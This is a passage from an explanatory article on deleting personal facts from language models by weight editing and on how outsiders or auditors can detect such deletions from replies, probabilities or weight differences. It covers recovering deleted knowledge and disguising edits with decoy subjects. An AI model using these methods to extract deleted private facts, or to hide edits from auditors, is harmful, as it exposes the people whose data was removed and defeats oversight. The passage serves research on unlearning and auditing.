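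On zsRE the results were much weaker. The old-answer score in Llama-3.2 fell from 33.8 to 29.8 with MEMIT, 27.7 with AlphaEdit and 25.3 with the gradient version. The gradient version also lowered the score on unrelated facts from 29.6 to 25.3. The closed-form version lowered the old-answer score the most, to 20.7, but it also lowered the score on unrelated facts to 20.5 and raised perplexity from 12.9 to 14.5. Much of that apparent forgetting was probably general damage, since the edit removes up to a third of a layer's output directions.

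Deleting more facts with the same editor also did more harm to neighbouring facts. In Qwen-3, MEMIT and AlphaEdit hardly affected the neighbourhood score when they deleted 50 facts, but each lowered it by about 2 points, or roughly a sixth of the correct answers, when they deleted 1,000.

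## Can an outsider tell that a fact was deleted?

Someone who has a model's weights from before and after a closed-form edit can usually tell that the model was edited, and often whose facts were changed, whatever the replacement. For someone who can only question the model, detection depends heavily on the replacement. The word "dummy" reveals a deletion almost at once, a refusal is weaker evidence, and a counterfactual looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know the right answer.

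### What a detected deletion reveals

Suppose a man asks a company to delete his old fraud conviction from its model, and the model then completes "He was convicted of" with "dummy". An employer who tries this prompt can guess that he was convicted of something and that somebody wanted the fact removed, but doesn't learn what the offence was.

Detection can also help people who want to recover the deleted knowledge. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* that someone who can tell which public models have lost knowledge can concentrate on those.

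An auditor can use the same signs. The man may want proof that the company acted on his request, and a regulator may want to check that the company changed nothing else. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* that policymakers consider making auditable edits a standard requirement. But finding an edit to the right subject doesn't prove that the fact is gone, because reworded questions often bring a deleted answer back.

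### How much does one reply tell an outsider?

Suppose an unedited model refuses 5% of questions of a certain kind, and an edited model refuses 95% of the questions whose answers the edit deleted. A refusal is then 19 times as likely after a deletion as without one, so it multiplies the odds of a deletion by 19. An outsider who put the probability of a deletion at 1% (odds of 1 to 99) should raise it to 16% (odds of 19 to 99) after one refusal.

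The table compares this with other replies, assuming that an untouched model outputs "dummy" once in a million replies and that the outsider can't check whether an ordinary answer is true.

| Reply | Untouched model | Edited model | Odds multiplied by | Probability of deletion, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, on a topic where refusals are rare | 5% | 95% | 19 | 16% |
| Refusal, on a topic where refusals are common | 60% | 95% | 1.6 | 1.6% |
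| "dummy" | 0.0001% | 95% | 950,000 | 99.99% |
| An ordinary answer, after a counterfactual edit | 95% | 95% | 1 | 1% |

An empty reply would be nearly as strong a sign of deletion as "dummy" if the unedited model almost never gives one. How much a refusal reveals depends on how often unedited models refuse similar questions. A refusal to name the capital of France would be unusual, but many models decline to give a stranger's phone number. Repeating the question adds little evidence, because an edited model that refused once will probably refuse again.

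The key mainly encodes the subject, so a refusal may spread to questions about the man's job and birthplace. Several refusals about one person give an outsider stronger evidence that an edit targeted him, but make it harder to tell which fact the edit deleted.

In a large batch of edits, a shared target may also change the model's answers about people who never requested a deletion. If the edited model outputs "dummy" for 10% of the people who aren't on the deletion list, that reply multiplies the odds that a given person is on the list by only 9.5. The reply still shows beyond reasonable doubt that somebody edited the model, and it can make people who never requested a deletion look as if they did.

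### Signs in the probabilities

An outsider who can see the model's probabilities has more evidence. A maximum-entropy target is conspicuous because it spreads probability nearly evenly over 50,000 words, while even a model that doesn't know where a landmark is will normally favour the names of places.

Erasing a fact can leave a gap in the model's ranking of possible answers. When asked which city a United States landmark is in, an unedited model gives some probability to most large American cities. If Portland and Denver rank near the top but "Seattle" ranks below thousands of words that make no sense, an outsider can suspect an erasure and guess that the erased answer was Seattle. The Head Projection objective should leave a smaller gap, because it stops pushing the old answer down at a set point.

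Edits that write a named string tend to make the model too confident. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tested whether a classifier can use this overconfidence to detect edited facts. The study made 1,000 edits per setting in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT and two methods that train a second network to predict the weight change. It kept only the successful edits and trained each classifier on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. The classifiers took as input the model's last hidden state and its 1,000 highest next-word probabilities.

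The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged facts that had been edited with the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged. The same procedure scored between 46% and 50% on an unedited model, which is no better than chance.

| Editor | Hidden state and probabilities | Probabilities only |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.7–98.0 | 89.2–96.4 |
| MEMIT | 74.2–88.7 | 67.5–86.7 |

Classifiers trained on edits to the original models worked about as well on edits to versions that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. An outsider therefore doesn't need examples of edits to the exact model they suspect, although the study assumed the outsider knows the editing method.

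The high scores are less impressive when edits are rare. In the best case, ROME in GPT-J on zsRE, 98.6% of the flagged facts were edits. If half of the tested facts were edited, as the control scores suggest, a flag multiplies the odds that a fact was edited by about 70. But if only one fact in 1,000 were edited, a flagged fact would be an edit only about 7% of the time. For MEMIT in GPT-2 XL, a flag multiplies the odds by only about 3.5.

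All of these edits wrote ordinary new answers instead of deleting a fact. The results probably carry over to edits that write "dummy" or a refusal, because those also make one string nearly certain, but they may not carry over to erasure or maximum entropy, which don't.

Sun and colleagues use the same overconfidence to work out which question an edit was about. They measure how far the entropy of the next word falls relative to its new level. The five-word example with Madrid, where the entropy was 1.36 bits before the edit, shows how much this measure depends on the target.

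| Target | Entropy after the edit | Fall relative to the new level |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| "dummy" | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| Erasure | 1.58 | −0.1 |
| Maximum entropy | 2.32 | −0.4 |

A test for falls in entropy alone would miss the last two edits. Testing for rises as well would detect the maximum-entropy edit, but could still miss erasure because it changes the entropy so little.

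### Broken replies after larger deletions

Chen and colleagues studied actual deletions, though not closed-form ones. They used two methods, RMU and negative preference optimisation (NPO), to train four chat models with 7 to 34 billion parameters to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. RMU trains the model's hidden states on the text to be forgotten towards a fixed random vector. *GROM*'s corruption shift makes a similar change by formula. NPO trains the model to give the text to be forgotten a lower probability.

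A classifier then had to distinguish each unlearned model from its original, a task on which guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent across the four models.

| Method | Replies about forgotten topics | Replies to general exam questions | Internal activations, either kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 91–95 | 54–96 | 98–100 |
| NPO | 99.7–100 | 98.9–99.9 | 99–100 |

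Classifiers detected RMU from the text of general replies 96% of the time in the largest model but rarely in the smallest. NPO was easy to detect because it also damaged replies unrelated to the forgotten topics. The main tests compare only original and unlearned models, so the classifiers might also flag a model after ordinary fine-tuning.

On forgotten topics, RMU raised the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities from 4.4 to 7.3, while NPO reduced it to almost zero. The pattern was similar in two other models. For Qwen2.5, the paper's NPO figures are identical to the original model's on every measure, which looks like a copying error.

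Methods that don't specify a replacement can thus leave an unusually flat or unusually peaked distribution. A closed-form edit of one fact should be much harder to detect from unrelated questions, because single ROME deletions in GPT-J barely affected random facts, whereas these methods changed whole subject areas.

### Comparing the weights before and after

When the original model is public, an outsider can subtract its weights from those of the edited model. A ROME edit changes only one matrix, and the difference has rank one, meaning that every column is a multiple of one vector, the residual, and every row is a multiple of another, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. Ordinary training rarely makes a rank-one change to only one matrix.

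The replacement target affects only the residual. The other vector depends on the subject's key and on C, so changing the target from a refusal to a counterfactual does not hide whom the edit was about.

Sun and colleagues tested how well an outsider can identify the edited subjects. They edited GPT-J, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, using facts from CounterFact and zsRE. The rank of the difference generally equals the number of edits. They also estimated the edited keys from the difference and compared them with the keys of candidate names. The table gives the percentage of edited subjects they identified after 100 joint edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, alongside the percentage for a simpler method that compares only the two models' outputs.

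| Model | From the weights | From the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 95–99 | 86–96 |
| Llama-3 | 99 | 43–69 |
| Qwen2.5 | 94–99 | 51–59 |

The method can confirm a suspicion about a name, but it can't find one that isn't on the outsider's list of candidates. The edits wrote ordinary new answers, but the formula gives no reason to expect a different result for "dummy" or a refusal. Once an outsider knows the subject and the question, they can often get the old answer from the public original model. Publishing an edited model next to its original may therefore draw attention to the fact the edit was supposed to remove.

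Counting edits works less well when several facts share a subject. TOFU's 400 questions cover 20 authors, so their keys may point in only slightly more than 20 clearly different directions.

Writing the same new value in every edit can reveal that the edits were deletions and not corrections. Suppose the old values have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the new value has length 3 and is at right angles to them all. Any two residuals (new value minus old value) then have a cosine similarity of 0.9. If each edit instead writes a different value of length 3, all at right angles to one another and to the old values, the similarity is zero. A hundred edits to unrelated subjects with nearly parallel residuals would look like a list of deletions. In practice the search finds a separate value for each fact, so the alignment would be weaker.

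*GROM*'s two kinds of shift leave different traces. Representation corruption uses the same direction at every position, so its formula gives a rank-one change no matter how many facts it deletes, which hides the number of facts. Token suppression in the output matrix reveals more, because each row of that matrix produces the score of one word and the formula changes only the rows of the words it suppresses. Anyone who compared the original and edited matrices row by row would get a list of distinctive words from the deleted text, probably including parts of the answers.

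### Can an editor disguise the weight change?

Sun and colleagues also propose a defence that mixes the keys of unrelated real subjects into the edit. The difference then points partly to these decoys, while the output for the edited keys stays the same. They tested it in Llama-3 with 100 edits. Without the defence, the true subjects had an average rank of 51 on the attacker's list of suspects, close to the best possible average of 50.5. At a moderate strength of the defence, they averaged 394 with MEMIT and 399 with AlphaEdit, and the edits still worked. At a higher strength, AlphaEdit's success rate fell to 46%.

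The defence hides whose facts changed, but the rank still shows that edits took place. The defence doesn't change the replies to the edited questions, so it can't disguise a "dummy". As the defence gets stronger, the model makes more false statements about the decoys. If the decoys are real people, they may also appear to have asked for a deletion.

Fine-tuning the whole model after the edit might be a simpler way to blur the difference, since it adds other changes. But as noted earlier, this training may weaken the deletion.

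### What the edited weights show on their own

An outsider who doesn't have the original model can't subtract its weights from the edited ones, but can still detect some edits. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied mainly single counterfactual edits, most of them closed-form. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the rows of a ROME update point the same way, so the rows of the edited matrix are much more similar to one another than those of the corresponding matrices in other layers. In Llama 3, the update's rows split about evenly between two opposite directions, and the edited matrix lacks this sign.

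A second sign of an edit, which does not depend on the rows, is how much the model's output varies when parts of the matrix are removed. Youssef and colleagues removed up to 15 of a matrix's strongest components, one after another, and counted how many different continuations the model gave for passages from Wikipedia. In GPT-J, the average was 1.37 for unedited matrices and 2.46 for edited ones. In Llama 3, the gap was smaller, with 1.36 for unedited matrices and 1.84 for edited ones.

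They also trained models to predict the answer an edit had written, given only the edited matrix. They trained on 600 edits and tested on other edits from the same relations.

| Editor | Model | Written answer identified |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 98% |
| ROME | Llama 3 | 96% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 | 91% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 | 91% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 66% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 2% |
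| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 | 3% |

Youssef and colleagues attribute the AlphaEdit result to its edits being less dominant in the matrix. This doesn't protect against someone who has the original weights, because Sun and colleagues could identify the subjects of AlphaEdit edits as reliably as those of MEMIT edits.

For a deletion, the written answer would be "dummy" or a refusal. An outsider who found it would learn that something had been deleted but not what, while one who found a counterfactual would learn only a false answer. To narrow down the fact, Youssef and colleagues also predicted the edited relation from the matrix. Choosing among 30 relations, they were right 65% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 27% in Llama 3, compared with about 4% for a baseline. A related method, also without the original weights, restored the model's earlier output for up to 94% of edits.

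Some of the newer deletion methods should be visible in the weights, judging by how they work rather than by a detection test. Anyone who inspects the model can find the token that UniErase adds to the vocabulary, and a separate adapter is equally easy to find. After 50 deletions with ZeroUnlearn's closed-form version, the edited matrix should produce almost no output in the directions that the deleted values spanned. There can be up to 50 of these directions, which would be unusual in a matrix that came straight from training.

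### Can a reply be both honest and undetectable?

A reply doesn't reveal a deletion if an unedited model would give it just as often to comparable questions. Suppose a chat model already refuses 95% of questions about private people's phone numbers. If it refuses at the same rate after a deletion, a refusal doesn't change the odds that a fact was deleted. The refusal is also honest, as long as the deletion worked.

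The Space Needle is a harder case because nearly every model can give its location. Any admission of ignorance would stand out, and the only inconspicuous reply other than the truth is a wrong city. Matching a model retrained without the fact, which Forget Quality partly tests, is a good way to avoid detection. But if the retrained model would guess, the edited model would also have to guess, and could give a false answer.

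A company can make refusals less revealing by refusing more often. If its model declines every request for a home address with "I can't share that", the reply is true whether or not anyone asked for a deletion. But the model then also refuses users with harmless questions, such as someone looking for a historic house.

Even a common refusal can reveal a deletion if the model gives it too high a probability. ROME usually makes one wording about 95% likely, while an unedited model may spread that probability over many wordings. Stopping ROME's search earlier would make the reply look more natural, but a weaker edit is also more likely to leak the old answer when someone rewords the question.

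None of this hides the deletion when the original weights are public, because comparing them with the edited weights points to the subject, whatever the model replies. If the original weights are private, the company can announce that it deletes personal facts on request without naming anyone, release only the edited model, and give the original weights and the list of deletions to an auditor in confidence. The auditor can then check each edit and test whether the model still gives the old answers, while people who question the public model see only refusals like those it gives about anyone else.
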